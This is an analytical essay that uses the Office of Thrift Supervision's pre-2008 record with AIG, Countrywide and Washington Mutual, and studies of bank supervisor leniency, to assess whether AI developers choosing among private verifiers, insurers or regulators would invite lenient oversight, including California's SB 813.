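# Regulator shopping: the Office of Thrift Supervision before 2008 and what it suggests for AI oversight

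## How AIG and Countrywide chose their regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was the US federal agency that regulated thrifts and their parent companies from 1989 to 2011. A thrift is a savings bank or savings and loan association, which must hold most of its assets in mortgage lending. Two of the firms under the OTS when the 2008 financial crisis began had chosen it as their regulator. American International Group (AIG), an insurance group, did so by setting up a small thrift, and Countrywide Financial, a giant mortgage lender, did so by converting its national bank into one. AIG needed a government rescue in September 2008, Countrywide had to sell itself to avoid failure, and Congress later abolished the OTS.

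In debates about artificial intelligence, the episode serves as a warning that developers who can choose their overseer will look for the most lenient country, agency or auditor. On this reasoning, governments should not split AI oversight among many bodies. How far the history supports this depends on what AIG and Countrywide chose and why.

Regulator shopping means that a firm arranges its affairs so that the regulator it prefers, usually a more lenient one, has authority over it. Regulatory arbitrage is broader and means exploiting any difference between rules, possibly without changing regulator. One example is AIG's derivatives business, which sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a loan or bond goes bad. These worked much like insurance, but deregulation had barred state insurance regulators from policing them, according to Insurance Journal's (2011) report on the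 official inquiry into the crisis. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. It can happen to an agency with no rivals, whereas shopping requires at least two regulators and a firm that can move between them.

In testimony to Congress reproduced by Consumer Watchdog, a witness correctly argued that letting companies pick their regulator creates the opportunity for "regulatory arbitrage". That term refers to a result of companies being able to choose their regulator, though people often confuse it with the ability to choose.

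### What the law let a firm choose

A US bank operates under a charter, a legal licence, and before 2008 the type of charter determined which federal agency was its main regulator. *Financial Market Regulation* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows which agency regulated each type of charter and how many institutions each agency oversaw in 2005.

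| Charter | Main federal regulator | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | 1,933 |
| State bank, member of the Federal Reserve | Federal Reserve | 907 |
| State bank, not a member | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | 5,245 |
| Thrift | OTS | 866 |

A bank picked its regulator by picking its charter, and it could switch later if the new agency approved the conversion. This arrangement, in which a firm answers only to the regulator it picks, is alternative authority. The American system also had overlapping authority, in which several regulators have power over the same firm at once. The FDIC, which insured deposits, was a second regulator for every insured bank, whatever its charter. If a national bank had a parent company, the OCC supervised the bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent.

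The thrift charter interested firms that weren't really banks because it affected who supervised the parent company. A corporate group could have a consolidated supervisor, a regulator responsible for the whole group and not only for its bank. The Federal Reserve supervised companies that owned banks, and the OTS supervised companies that owned thrifts. The Securities and Exchange Commission ran a third programme, for five investment banks that had volunteered. The thrift could be a very small part of the group. Michael Finn, a regional director of the OTS, explained in his testimony on AIG, *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), that once a company acquires or charters a thrift, the OTS may examine the company and its subsidiaries. He stressed that Congress had meant this power mainly to stop parents from harming their thrifts, not to keep the parents out of trouble.

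In this way the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency for savings banks, became the consolidated supervisor of AIG, General Electric, General Motors and Merrill Lynch. In its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2007* (2007), the agency reported $1.57 trillion of assets in thrifts and about $8.5 trillion of US assets in the companies that owned them.

Congress restricted thrift ownership in 1999 with the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. Until then, a company that owned a single thrift could also run a ski resort or a chain of shops. The act limited new owners to financial business but exempted existing ones. A retroactive deadline shut out Wal-Mart, which had applied for a thrift. Insurers and securities firms could still choose between regulators, and arguably had a better choice than before, because the act also made it easier for them to combine with ordinary banks under the Federal Reserve. Waldmann's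 *Shopping for Regulators* quotes Bart Dzivi, a former counsel to the Senate Banking Committee, who remembered "a stampede by commercial and financial firms" for thrift charters to get the OTS as their consolidated supervisor.

### Why the OTS wanted to be chosen

The OTS received no money from Congress. Twice a year it charged each thrift a fee based on the institution's size, condition and complexity, and it lost that fee if the thrift converted to another charter. In the 2007 fiscal year, these fees brought in $217.5 million of the agency's $242.8 million in revenue, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Office of Thrift Supervision's Fiscal Years 2007 and 2006* (2007).

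The usual account adds that the agency was desperate because its industry was dying. NPR's *Regulating AIG* reports that the OTS opened in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, when thrifts were failing by the hundreds, and that staff who feared for their jobs went to industry meetings to promote the agency's services. Later figures give this account some support. The agency's staff fell from 1,281 in 1999 to 882 in 2004, according to the Office of Thrift Supervision's *Fourth Quarter 2007 Thrift Industry Report* (2008), and the number of thrifts kept falling, from 866 in 2005 to 831 in 2007.

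But by the time Countrywide arrived, the agency was growing. Thrift assets had risen by more than 55 percent in five years. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2008* (2008) reports that revenue rose from $181.7 million in 2004 to $267.3 million in 2008, and that staff recovered to 1,069. In 2007 the OTS took in $24.7 million more than it spent.

The OTS relied on payments from a few very large thrifts. Washington Mutual, the biggest, paid at least $30 million a year between 2003 and 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of OTS revenue, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the report of a Senate subcommittee that investigated the agency. (The two figures don't quite fit in the early years, since $30 million would have been over 16 percent of revenue in 2004.) The OTS had also just seen that big thrifts could leave. In 2006 Citigroup decided to move $174 billion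 of assets out of two thrifts and into its national bank, and Capital One announced a similar shift. Countrywide's $88.9 billion in assets, equal to nearly 6 percent of all thrift assets in 2007, was therefore valuable to the agency. Dependence on a few large thrifts seems to explain the agency's eagerness better than decline does, and it persists even when the industry is booming.

The Office of Thrift Supervision eagerly promoted its charter. John Reich, its director from August 2005, wrote in the 2007 annual report that a major goal was to highlight the strengths of the thrift charter "for new and existing institutions". Agency staff toured banking conferences with a new information booth. Their main selling points were nationwide branching, a single regulator for thrift and parent, and preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Preemption freed lenders from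 state rules on lending, but none of the three was leniency as such. The agency also promised supervision "with a minimum of burden on the industry".

Reich's predecessor, James Gilleran, had been less subtle. At a 2003 event to announce cuts in regulation, other officials posed with garden shears and Gilleran brought a chainsaw. The agency referred to the banks it oversaw as "customers", ProPublica noted, and in a May 2007 email that the Senate investigators found, quoted in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, Reich described Washington Mutual as "my largest constituent". (Reich told the senators that the word was a habit from working on Capitol Hill.)

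The OTS and the OCC both had a reason to compete. Both were funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, so the OCC lost money when Countrywide left.

### AIG, 1999

Official records show that AIG founded a new thrift, although some published accounts say it bought one. *Approval of Applications for Permission to Organize a Federal Savings Bank* (1999), an Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) order dated December 9, 1999, let AIG and its affiliates create AIG Federal Savings Bank in Wilmington, Delaware. The order also waived a rule about local directors that applied only to newly created thrifts. CBS News' *Did AIG Find the Dumbest Regulator in Town?* instead says that AIG's chief executive, Hank Greenberg, bought a savings and loan in Newport Beach, California, in June 1999, and ProPublica also describes a purchase. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which monitored the government's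 bailouts, dates the charter to May 2000, probably because the bank opened that year. AIG did get approval to buy another bank, American General's, in August 2001, but the OTS was already its supervisor by then.

AIG said it wanted a federal charter so it could sell more to consumers. The Office of Thrift Supervision's press release *OTS Grants AIG Federal Charter* (1999) described a full-service office in Wilmington that would do most of its business by telephone and mail. The office was a tiny addition to a group with $259 billion in assets.

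The trade press saw timing as another attraction. American Banker's *AIG Becomes One Of The Last Insurers To Get Thrift Charter* reported that AIG had waited more than two years for approval, so it must have applied by late 1997, and that it was approved under the old rules. If it had applied under the new law, it could not have been sure of keeping its commercial businesses, including the Stowe Mountain ski resort in Vermont. One analyst thought AIG simply wanted a thrift charter "in their back pocket". Karen Shaw Petrou, a banking consultant, said of the wider rush of applicants that people had filed "often really without a clear idea of why".

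The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry, considered this regulator shopping. According to Insurance Journal, it listed AIG's selection of a weak US regulator among the factors in the firm's failure. AIG certainly chose a charter that made the OTS its regulator, but there is much less evidence that it did so because the OTS was weak.

The dates don't fit that reading well. AIG's derivatives unit had existed since 1987, and it was between 2003 and 2005, long after the application, that it wrote most of the swaps that later sank the group. NPR's account, in which companies "got the message" from Gilleran's chainsaw and went to get thrifts, can't be right for AIG, whose charter came more than three years earlier. In 1999, an insurance group with neither a bank nor a thrift also had no federal consolidated supervisor, and state insurance departments looked at the parent company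 only so far as it affected their insurers. The thrift charter therefore gave AIG a federal supervisor it would otherwise have lacked, rather than an escape from a stricter one.

OTS supervision later became more useful to AIG. From 2005 the European Union required financial conglomerates operating there to have a consolidated supervisor, either a European one or an equivalent one in their home country. In January 2007 the OTS learned that its supervision of AIG counted as equivalent. AIG was almost certainly not planning for this in 1997.

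### Countrywide, 2007

Countrywide is the better example because it already had two federal regulators and left both. It had acquired a national bank in May 2001, which put the bank under the OCC and the parent company under the Federal Reserve. In November 2006 it announced that it would give up the national charter and become a thrift. Judging by the date of Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide's Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007), the OTS approved the switch in the week of March 8, 2007. The new thrift began operating on March 12.

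Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, explained the decision in a statement printed in National Mortgage News. He said the company would be better placed to grow with "a single primary regulator, as opposed to the current dual-regulator structure", and that the OTS's focus on housing suited its business. This reason makes sense, but it fits the larger argument awkwardly, because Countrywide was objecting to having two regulators at once and escaped them by choosing a different one.

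Outsiders gave two further reasons at the time, which American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) set beside the official one:

- **Mortgage guidance.** On September 29, 2006, the federal banking agencies had issued joint guidelines on disclosure and underwriting for "alternative" mortgages. The text was the same for everyone, but the industry expected the OTS to apply it with more restraint. "The OTS is a little more relaxed," one thrift executive said. A thrift lobbyist had a kinder explanation, that the agency understood mortgage lending better.
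- **Preemption.** The OCC was about to defend before the Supreme Court its power to let subsidiaries of national banks ignore state laws, and it might lose. The OTS stood on firmer legal ground.

After the crash, a former Countrywide executive told The Washington Post, in remarks that ProPublica summarised, that the firm had expected the OTS to be "more lenient". The executive gave the example of property appraisals. The OCC and the Federal Reserve kept loan officers at large banks from choosing appraisers, because a loan officer who wants a deal to close benefits from a high valuation. The OTS, the executive said, "sold themselves on having a more liberal interpretation" of that restriction. The Post's own article, reprinted as *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), reported that the OTS had promised more flexible oversight of mortgage lending. Scott Polakoff, then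 the agency's deputy director, said that it had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment.

The account is fairly credible, even though it comes from one unnamed executive speaking after the collapse, because it matches what people in the industry were saying in November 2006, before there was a collapse to explain. Leniency was probably part of what Countrywide wanted. Firms can't all have wanted it, since Citigroup switched in the opposite direction the same year.

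### The argument in six premises

The warning drawn from these events for AI has six parts:

1. Firms could choose their regulator.
2. The regulator gained by being chosen.
3. It therefore became lenient. (Where several regulators ease their demands to attract or keep firms, the name for this is competition in laxity.)
4. The leniency did serious harm.
5. AI developers have, or will have, a similar choice.
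6. AI oversight should therefore not be fragmented.

Charter law and the OTS's own accounts show that firms could choose their regulator and that the OTS gained fee revenue when they chose it. Concluding that the OTS was therefore lenient requires separate evidence, because the OCC also collected fees and Countrywide apparently found the OCC too strict. The argument's conclusion also introduces the word "fragmented", which could mean that a developer picks one of several overseers or that it answers to several at once.

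## Whether choice made the regulator lenient, and whether leniency did the harm

Long before 2008, people worried that letting banks choose their regulator would make regulators lenient. In 1974 Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of competition in laxity. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, quotes his remark that agencies "are sometimes played off against one another". The worry arises because agencies depend on fees from the banks they supervise, and Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, shows how much revenue an agency can lose when one bank leaves. When Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27 percent of its revenue.

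The opposing view is that regulators that face no competition are too strict. They take the blame when a bank fails and get little credit for permitting a useful change, so they tend to refuse. Rosen adds that some examiners may want a "quiet life" and prefer banks that are simple to examine. A bank that can switch regulators has some protection against this. In 1977 the legal scholar Kenneth Scott published a model of the dual banking system, in which banks choose between state and federal charters. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) cites it for the idea that competing agencies trim unnecessary rules. According to Calomiris (2009), banking historians have traditionally thought that such competition improves supervision.

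On both views, a regulator that firms can leave will become more lenient. They differ on whether the demands it drops were worth making, and to find out, we have to look at what happened to the banks.

### AIG: what the examiners missed

AIG's derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools loans or bonds, often mortgage bonds, and divides them into layers. Losses hit the lowest layer first. AIG insured only the top layer, which sat above one that already had the highest credit rating, so it would have owed nothing for defaults unless they were enormous.

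But under the contracts, AIG also had to hand over cash as security if a rating agency downgraded AIG or the CDO, or if the CDO's market value fell. AIG could therefore run out of cash before the layer it insured had lost anything to default.

That is roughly what happened, as Scott Polakoff, by then acting director of the OTS, told a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2009). He said that the CDOs had produced no realised credit losses by the end of 2008. (The swaps weren't quite as sound as this suggests. A Standard & Poor's analyst told the same hearing that his firm had expected about $8 billion in credit losses.)

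Finn lists several OTS reviews of the unit from 2004 onwards, and in March 2006 the agency reported weaknesses in stress testing, documentation and credit risk management to AIG's board. The unit had stopped selling the swaps in December 2005 because it had noticed that mortgage lending standards were declining, but it still had $80 billion of swaps. In early 2007 the OTS recommended that AIG revisit the assumptions in its models, which showed only a remote risk of loss until that June. The OTS downgraded its own rating of AIG in March 2008, six months before the rescue.

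Polakoff insisted that his examiners had understood the models, but they missed how much cash AIG might have to find. He told the House hearing that the "OTS should have, in 2004, stopped this book of business". This was a serious admission, since AIG was writing most of the swaps around that time. But he was admitting that the agency had misjudged the housing market, not that it had gone easy on AIG.

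At the same hearing, Polakoff also defended the agency by saying that nobody regulated credit default swaps. Finn repeated this in 2010 and added that the derivatives unit had no dealings with AIG's thrift, which was the OTS's main concern.

This is true, but a consolidated supervisor can object to the amount of risk a group is taking even if no rule covers the product, and by Finn's own account OTS examinations covered a parent company's capital and liquidity. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Polakoff's admission, because an agency can't have been wrong to let a business continue if it had no power to stop it. However, Finn did ask Congress to give future supervisors full enforcement authority over units like this one, so the OTS's power may have been doubtful.

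The supervisors that AIG hadn't chosen by acquiring a thrift did no better. Polakoff said that about $306 billion of AIG's roughly $430 billion in swaps sat in a subsidiary of a French bank that AIG owned, supervised by the French banking commission. State regulators oversaw AIG's insurance companies, which had lent out securities in return for cash that AIG had to repay or roll over about every two weeks. The companies put much of the cash into mortgage bonds, which then fell in value. This lending programme reached $90 billion and, along with the swaps, drained AIG's cash. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner testified that regulators in 20 states and more than 130 foreign governments had responsibility for parts of AIG, and that "no one was adequately aware" of what was going on.

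Weak supervision probably contributed to the harm at AIG, but there is little sign that the OTS was weak because it wanted to keep AIG's business.

### Washington Mutual: leniency without a move

The evidence of leniency is much stronger at Washington Mutual, a $300 billion thrift and the sixth-largest US bank when it failed in September 2008. The Senate subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, counted over 500 serious deficiencies that OTS examiners identified between 2004 and 2008 at the bank and its subprime lending arm, Long Beach. These included weak lending standards, poor risk management and faulty appraisal procedures. The bank would promise to correct them and then fail to do so, and the OTS took no public enforcement action in those five years. The subcommittee found that examiners were demoralised because their superiors were reluctant to use formal powers.

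The OTS could be firm with other thrifts. In June 2007, according to Finn, it imposed a formal agreement on AIG's thrift over its mortgage lending and made AIG set aside $128 million for borrowers. That thrift had only about $1 billion in assets. One comparison doesn't prove much, but this is what we would expect if the OTS was softest on the bank that paid it the most.

Washington Mutual hadn't recently switched to the OTS, so its treatment wasn't a reward for switching. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) describes the Senate's findings as regulatory capture, which can happen without a rival agency. The OTS may still have worried that the bank would leave, since it relied on the bank's fees and Citigroup had recently moved to the OCC. It may also have trusted the bank's managers. The subcommittee thought that the OTS relied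 on the bank to police itself once examiners had pointed out what was wrong. This might have come naturally to John Reich, the agency's director, who mentions in *Statement of John M. Reich* (2010) that he had spent 25 years as a community banker. The record doesn't show whether the agency was lenient because it feared losing the bank or because it trusted the managers, and both may well have contributed.

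It is clearer that leniency did harm than why the regulator was lenient. Agarwal and colleagues, drawing on the official investigations, attribute Washington Mutual's failure largely to delayed corrective action. They add that the failure would have used up the entire deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase hadn't taken over the bank's assets.

### Countrywide's timing, and firms that couldn't choose

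Countrywide is the best example of a firm leaving regulators it disliked, but it switched too late to be a good example of the harm this did. It came under the OTS in March 2007, the year subprime defaults began to spread. AIG's derivatives unit had noticed the decline in lending standards and stopped selling swaps fifteen months before Countrywide's move. Countrywide had therefore done much of its risky lending under the OCC and the Federal Reserve, and nothing the OTS later allowed can have caused those loans.

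The switch could still have made things somewhat worse. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, give a second reason for Countrywide's departure besides the OCC's strictness about appraisals. The Federal Reserve had criticized option ARMs, which are adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers choose how much to pay each month, sometimes less than the interest. Countrywide's old regulators were starting to object, and by leaving it may have escaped a correction, though a late one.

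The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects more broadly that competition between supervisors can't explain why so many other countries had a crisis. By its count, only three developed countries, the United States, Germany and Liechtenstein, had more than one bank supervisor. Northern Rock failed in Britain, which had only one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, couldn't choose their regulator, and Cato says the same of the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers. Three dissenting members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly argued that large financial firms had failed in several European countries with very different systems of supervision.

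Bear Stearns and Lehman are bad examples, since both had volunteered for the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme. The other examples rule out regulator shopping as the main cause of the crisis, but they don't show that leniency was harmless at the thrifts where it occurred. Washington Mutual could have failed because of both a housing crash that hit everyone and the unusually bad loans its regulator had let it make.

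### What the studies of bank regulators measure

It's hard to tell from single cases what another regulator would have done with the same firm, so economists have studied the ratings that examiners give banks. These run from 1 (best) to 5 and cover capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank rated 1 or 2 counts as sound. A rating of 3 or worse brings more frequent examinations, often higher fees, and sometimes orders to change.

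Banks pick their agencies, and a lenient agency may attract a different sort of bank, so comparing agencies' average ratings wouldn't show which agency is more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a rule that left banks no choice of examiner. From the mid-1990s, state and federal examiners took turns at most state-chartered banks, switching every 12 or 18 months regardless of the bank's condition. This let the researchers compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank, using data from 1996 to 2010.

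Federal examiners were tougher. They made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of those that lowered a bank's rating to 3 or worse, but only 45 percent of upgrades. The gap was largest for the rating of management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

This study measures leniency, and its design deliberately excludes shopping. Its evidence on harm is weaker. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank whose state examiners were especially lenient was more likely to get into severe distress later. The researchers' explanation for the leniency adds little to the case against letting banks choose their regulator. State examiners were more lenient mainly when local unemployment was high, and also when their departments lacked money and skilled staff. The researchers found no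 support for what they call the corruption hypothesis, which includes the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might later hire them.

Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision became significantly more lenient once the examiners alternated, because the tougher examiner was no longer involved in every period.

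CSBS (2012), the professional association of state bank supervisors, objected strongly to an earlier draft. It said that state and federal examiners confer throughout and often settle a rating together, so the study couldn't attribute a rating to either side. It also denied that a harsher rating is necessarily more accurate. And it complained that the paper opened with Washington Mutual, which no state regulated, when federal agencies had never taken formal enforcement action against the largest banks that taxpayers rescued. The argument about joint ratings is weaker than it looks, because ratings depended a good deal on whose turn it was to examine the bank, which shouldn't happen if the two sides really settled them together. The objection about accuracy is stronger, although the link between soft ratings and later distress partly answers it.

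Unlike the rotation and the reply, *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2017) concerns the OTS. It examines what happened to the agency's thrifts, about a tenth of all US depository institutions, when the OTS closed in July 2011 and they had to move to the OCC or the FDIC. Because the move was compulsory, the thrifts couldn't sort themselves by preference. The paper compares them with commercial banks lending in the same counties.

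After the move, the thrifts recognised more losses on their loans. Their new supervisors demanded better stress testing and closer monitoring of collateral, and more directors and executives left. Despite the stricter supervision, the thrifts' small business lending rose by roughly 10 percent on average. Lending rose at well-capitalised thrifts, especially those that had changed their management, but fell at thrifts with below-average capital.

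This is good evidence that the OTS was more lenient than the agencies that replaced it, and it counts against the idea that its leniency was just sensible restraint. It doesn't show why the OTS was lenient, and it doesn't measure losses in the crisis, which most of these thrifts had already survived.

Studies of banks that switched charters give more direct evidence on regulator shopping. Rezende looked at ratings from 1993 to 2012 at banks with assets between $20 million and $500 million. About a third of the national banks rated 3 that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with two thirds of those that switched to a state charter. State banks that switched to a national charter also did better than those that kept theirs.

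The banks that switched regulators may have been improving anyway. To account for this, Rezende used the fees that each agency would charge a bank of a given size. These fee schedules have jumps and kinks, which give some banks a reason to switch that is unrelated to their soundness. Using this method, Rezende estimated that switching raised a bank's chance of a good rating from about 87 percent to almost 100 percent. The last figure should be treated with some caution, because a simpler estimate was about 95 percent, and Rezende reports that most of the difference comes from the mathematical form of the model.

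The improvement appears in both directions, so one agency being laxer across the board can't explain it. It fits the theory that agencies compete by being lenient with newcomers, but it also fits the explanation that new examiners don't yet know the bank. When Vineyard Bank moved to the OCC in 2006, for example, an OCC official said that the agency hadn't known about some of the previous regulators' measures and would have rated the bank differently if it had. Colonial Bank looks more like deliberate shopping. It changed regulators three times and left the OCC in 2008 while the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, then failed in 2009.

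Studies disagree about whether switching leads to harm. Rosen counted 2,298 switches between the three main federal regulators of commercial banks from 1977 to 2003. Leaving out switches that followed mergers, he found that a bank's return on assets rose by about a tenth over the next five years, and the whole gain came from switches after 1991. Failures didn't rise. Based on the banks' condition when they switched, 1.82 percent were expected to fail within five years, and 1.46 percent did, a difference small enough to be chance. Rosen concluded that competition between regulators had been beneficial. But his earlier research, as reported in American Banker's *Research Scan*, found that banks switching between 1980 and 1993 did worse than similar banks that stayed, possibly because their managers were hiding bad news from examiners.

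Rezende's data run through the crisis, and in them the banks that switched regulators look worse. Among banks with the same ratings, those that had switched in the previous four years were 173 percent more likely to fail, with a yearly risk of 0.74 percent instead of 0.27 percent. He warns that riskier banks may be the ones that switch, so this doesn't show that switching causes failure. But it does suggest that the switchers' ratings were too generous. Rosen's figures stop before the crash, and a bank can take on a lot of extra risk in good years without failing.

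Neither study provides much evidence about firms the size of Countrywide or Washington Mutual. Only 14 of Rosen's 2,298 switches involved a bank with more than $10 billion in assets, and the largest banks in Rezende's study of ratings were about one six-hundredth the size of Washington Mutual. Losing a bank that small would barely reduce an agency's fee income.

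## Where AI developers can choose who oversees them

Countrywide could choose its regulator and later replace it, and the OTS gained fee income by taking the firm on. AI developers would be in a similar position if they could choose and switch overseers and offer each one something of value. Private verification comes closest to this arrangement. A developer can also choose which country or state to work in, but moving usually does much less to change who oversees it.

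### Buying oversight from a private regulator

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, a company that such a system would regulate. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each company would have to sign a contract with one of them. That regulator would set the detailed requirements, check that the company meets them, and have the power to fine it. Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at inventing better ways to oversee AI, and they hope the fees will draw investors and engineers into doing so.

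Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, companies could choose and switch regulators, and regulators would depend on the fees those companies pay. An obvious danger is that regulators would compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark answer that regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because each would have to achieve the required outcome to keep its licence.

That works if the government can see the outcome. Self-driving cars crash often enough for it to compare crash rates among different regulators' clients. But Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI (the most capable models) is the risk that a model helps someone make biological weapons, and nobody can wait for enough attacks to compute a rate. Hadfield and Clark would instead have a group of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe in this respect. A regulator could fall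 short of that standard for years without anyone noticing, and companies would have time to find out that it was the easiest to satisfy.

Hadfield and Clark take the danger seriously. They say the government could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that skimped on oversight to win business, and could limit any one regulator's share of the market. Competing regulators would also have a reason to expose each other's cheating. Hadfield and Clark cite two cases in which governments neglected such supervision. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before 2008, and the US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

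One of their arguments applies poorly to frontier AI. They say that a government could more easily supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. They concede that two or three developers couldn't sustain a competitive market of regulators. If three regulators each had two developers as clients, and all the developers paid equal fees, each regulator would get half its income from a single client. The OTS depended much less on Washington Mutual, which provided 12 to 15 percent of its revenue.

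*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies certify AI developers. A developer that met a body's safety standards and passed its yearly audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users misusing its models. It could still be sued if it was reckless or grossly negligent, or if the harm came from its own use of a model. Dean Ball, then a fellow at the non-profit Fathom, expects competition among these bodies to stop rules from becoming steadily more complex and expensive. This resembles the old argument for letting banks choose between state and federal charters. Developers could also decline certification altogether, so a strict body could lose a client without any rival gaining one.

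Under Ball's proposal, if the government revokes a lax body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a body that also certifies careless rivals, which makes it a cleverer safeguard than the threat of revocation alone. Countrywide faced no comparable loss if the OTS mishandled Washington Mutual.

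The penalty gets harder to use as more developers choose the lax body. Ball calls it a "blunt instrument" and wants the government to reserve it for serious misconduct. OTS officials hesitated to take formal action against one large bank, and a commission might hesitate longer before exposing several of the largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

Governments could also change how regulators are paid. *Both eyes open* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which private regulators compete for AI companies and the government sets the regulators' rewards. Paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour works badly in the model, because companies adjust to how hard the regulators are looking. The paper recommends paying them by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have caught. Regulators would then have some income that doesn't depend on pleasing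 clients, but the government would have to find out what they had missed.

### Who pays the verifier

The laws and bills that followed these proposals mostly call the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would typically select and pay their own IVOs. He compares IVOs to the credit rating agencies rather than to the OTS. Issuers shopped for the agency that would rate their securities most favourably, and he expects developers to find the most lenient IVO.

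Weil also doubts that the threat of losing a licence would stop IVOs from being lax. He argues that a government would need so much expertise to reliably tell a good IVO from a lax one that it would have little reason to use IVOs. This is a bit overstated, because checking a sample of an IVO's tests takes fewer people than inventing and running all of them, and Hadfield and Clark want private regulators mainly to invent tests. But Weil adds that the government would also have to withstand pressure from powerful companies, and using IVOs doesn't help with that.

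Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer and set a premium, and could demand safety improvements as a condition of cover. A developer could still shop around, but an insurer that assessed it too leniently would have to pay for the damage. Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing company that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, whereas much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought it.

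AIG's case counts against this proposal, since AIG misjudged the risk of its insurance-like swaps even though its own money was at stake. Weil's account of the limits of insurance helps explain why. Insurers have good reason to price likely harms correctly, but not extreme and improbable ones, because a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer whatever it had charged. AIG was covering a risk of roughly that kind. Weil would keep public oversight of such risks and make insurers disclose their risk assessments. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as US nuclear operators must. Insurance could therefore replace IVOs for ordinary harms, but the government would still have to deal with the worst ones.

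It's also unclear whether insurers want the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the safety controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature. According to Tech Policy Press, AIG itself is one of several insurers that have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. These reports mostly concern businesses that use AI. A frontier developer legally required to buy insurance would have more reason to let an insurer inspect it. Weil also points out that insurers covered satellites before they had any record of satellite losses.

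Another option is to make verifiers liable for bad certificates. But Langenbucher (2026) compares AI auditors with the gatekeepers of financial markets and argues that simply copying the strict liability others have proposed for finance would be inadequate.

### What the laws and bills allow

These systems are too new for anyone to know how AI verifiers behave when developers can choose among them. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, sets detailed rules for verifiers but doesn't require developers to hire one. (Weil, writing in July, thought the bill had failed.) The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for approving IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Nothing in the text stops a developer from choosing which IVO to hire. The developer can pay market rates, and the only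 restriction on the price is that it can't depend on the result.

That restriction bans the crudest way of buying a good report, but an IVO can still lose the next contract over a bad one.

SB 813 gives developers less reason to shop for an overseer than earlier versions would have. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill at first made certification a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later draft created only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the signed law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

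The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill even after amendments in August had weakened it. BSA (2026) warned that companies might feel they had to get audits to defend themselves in court. It also complained that the bill set few minimum qualifications for IVOs, so approved IVOs might vary substantially in expertise. An industry group has its own reasons for making these arguments, but if both are right, developers will need a favorable report and will be able to look for a lenient IVO to provide it.

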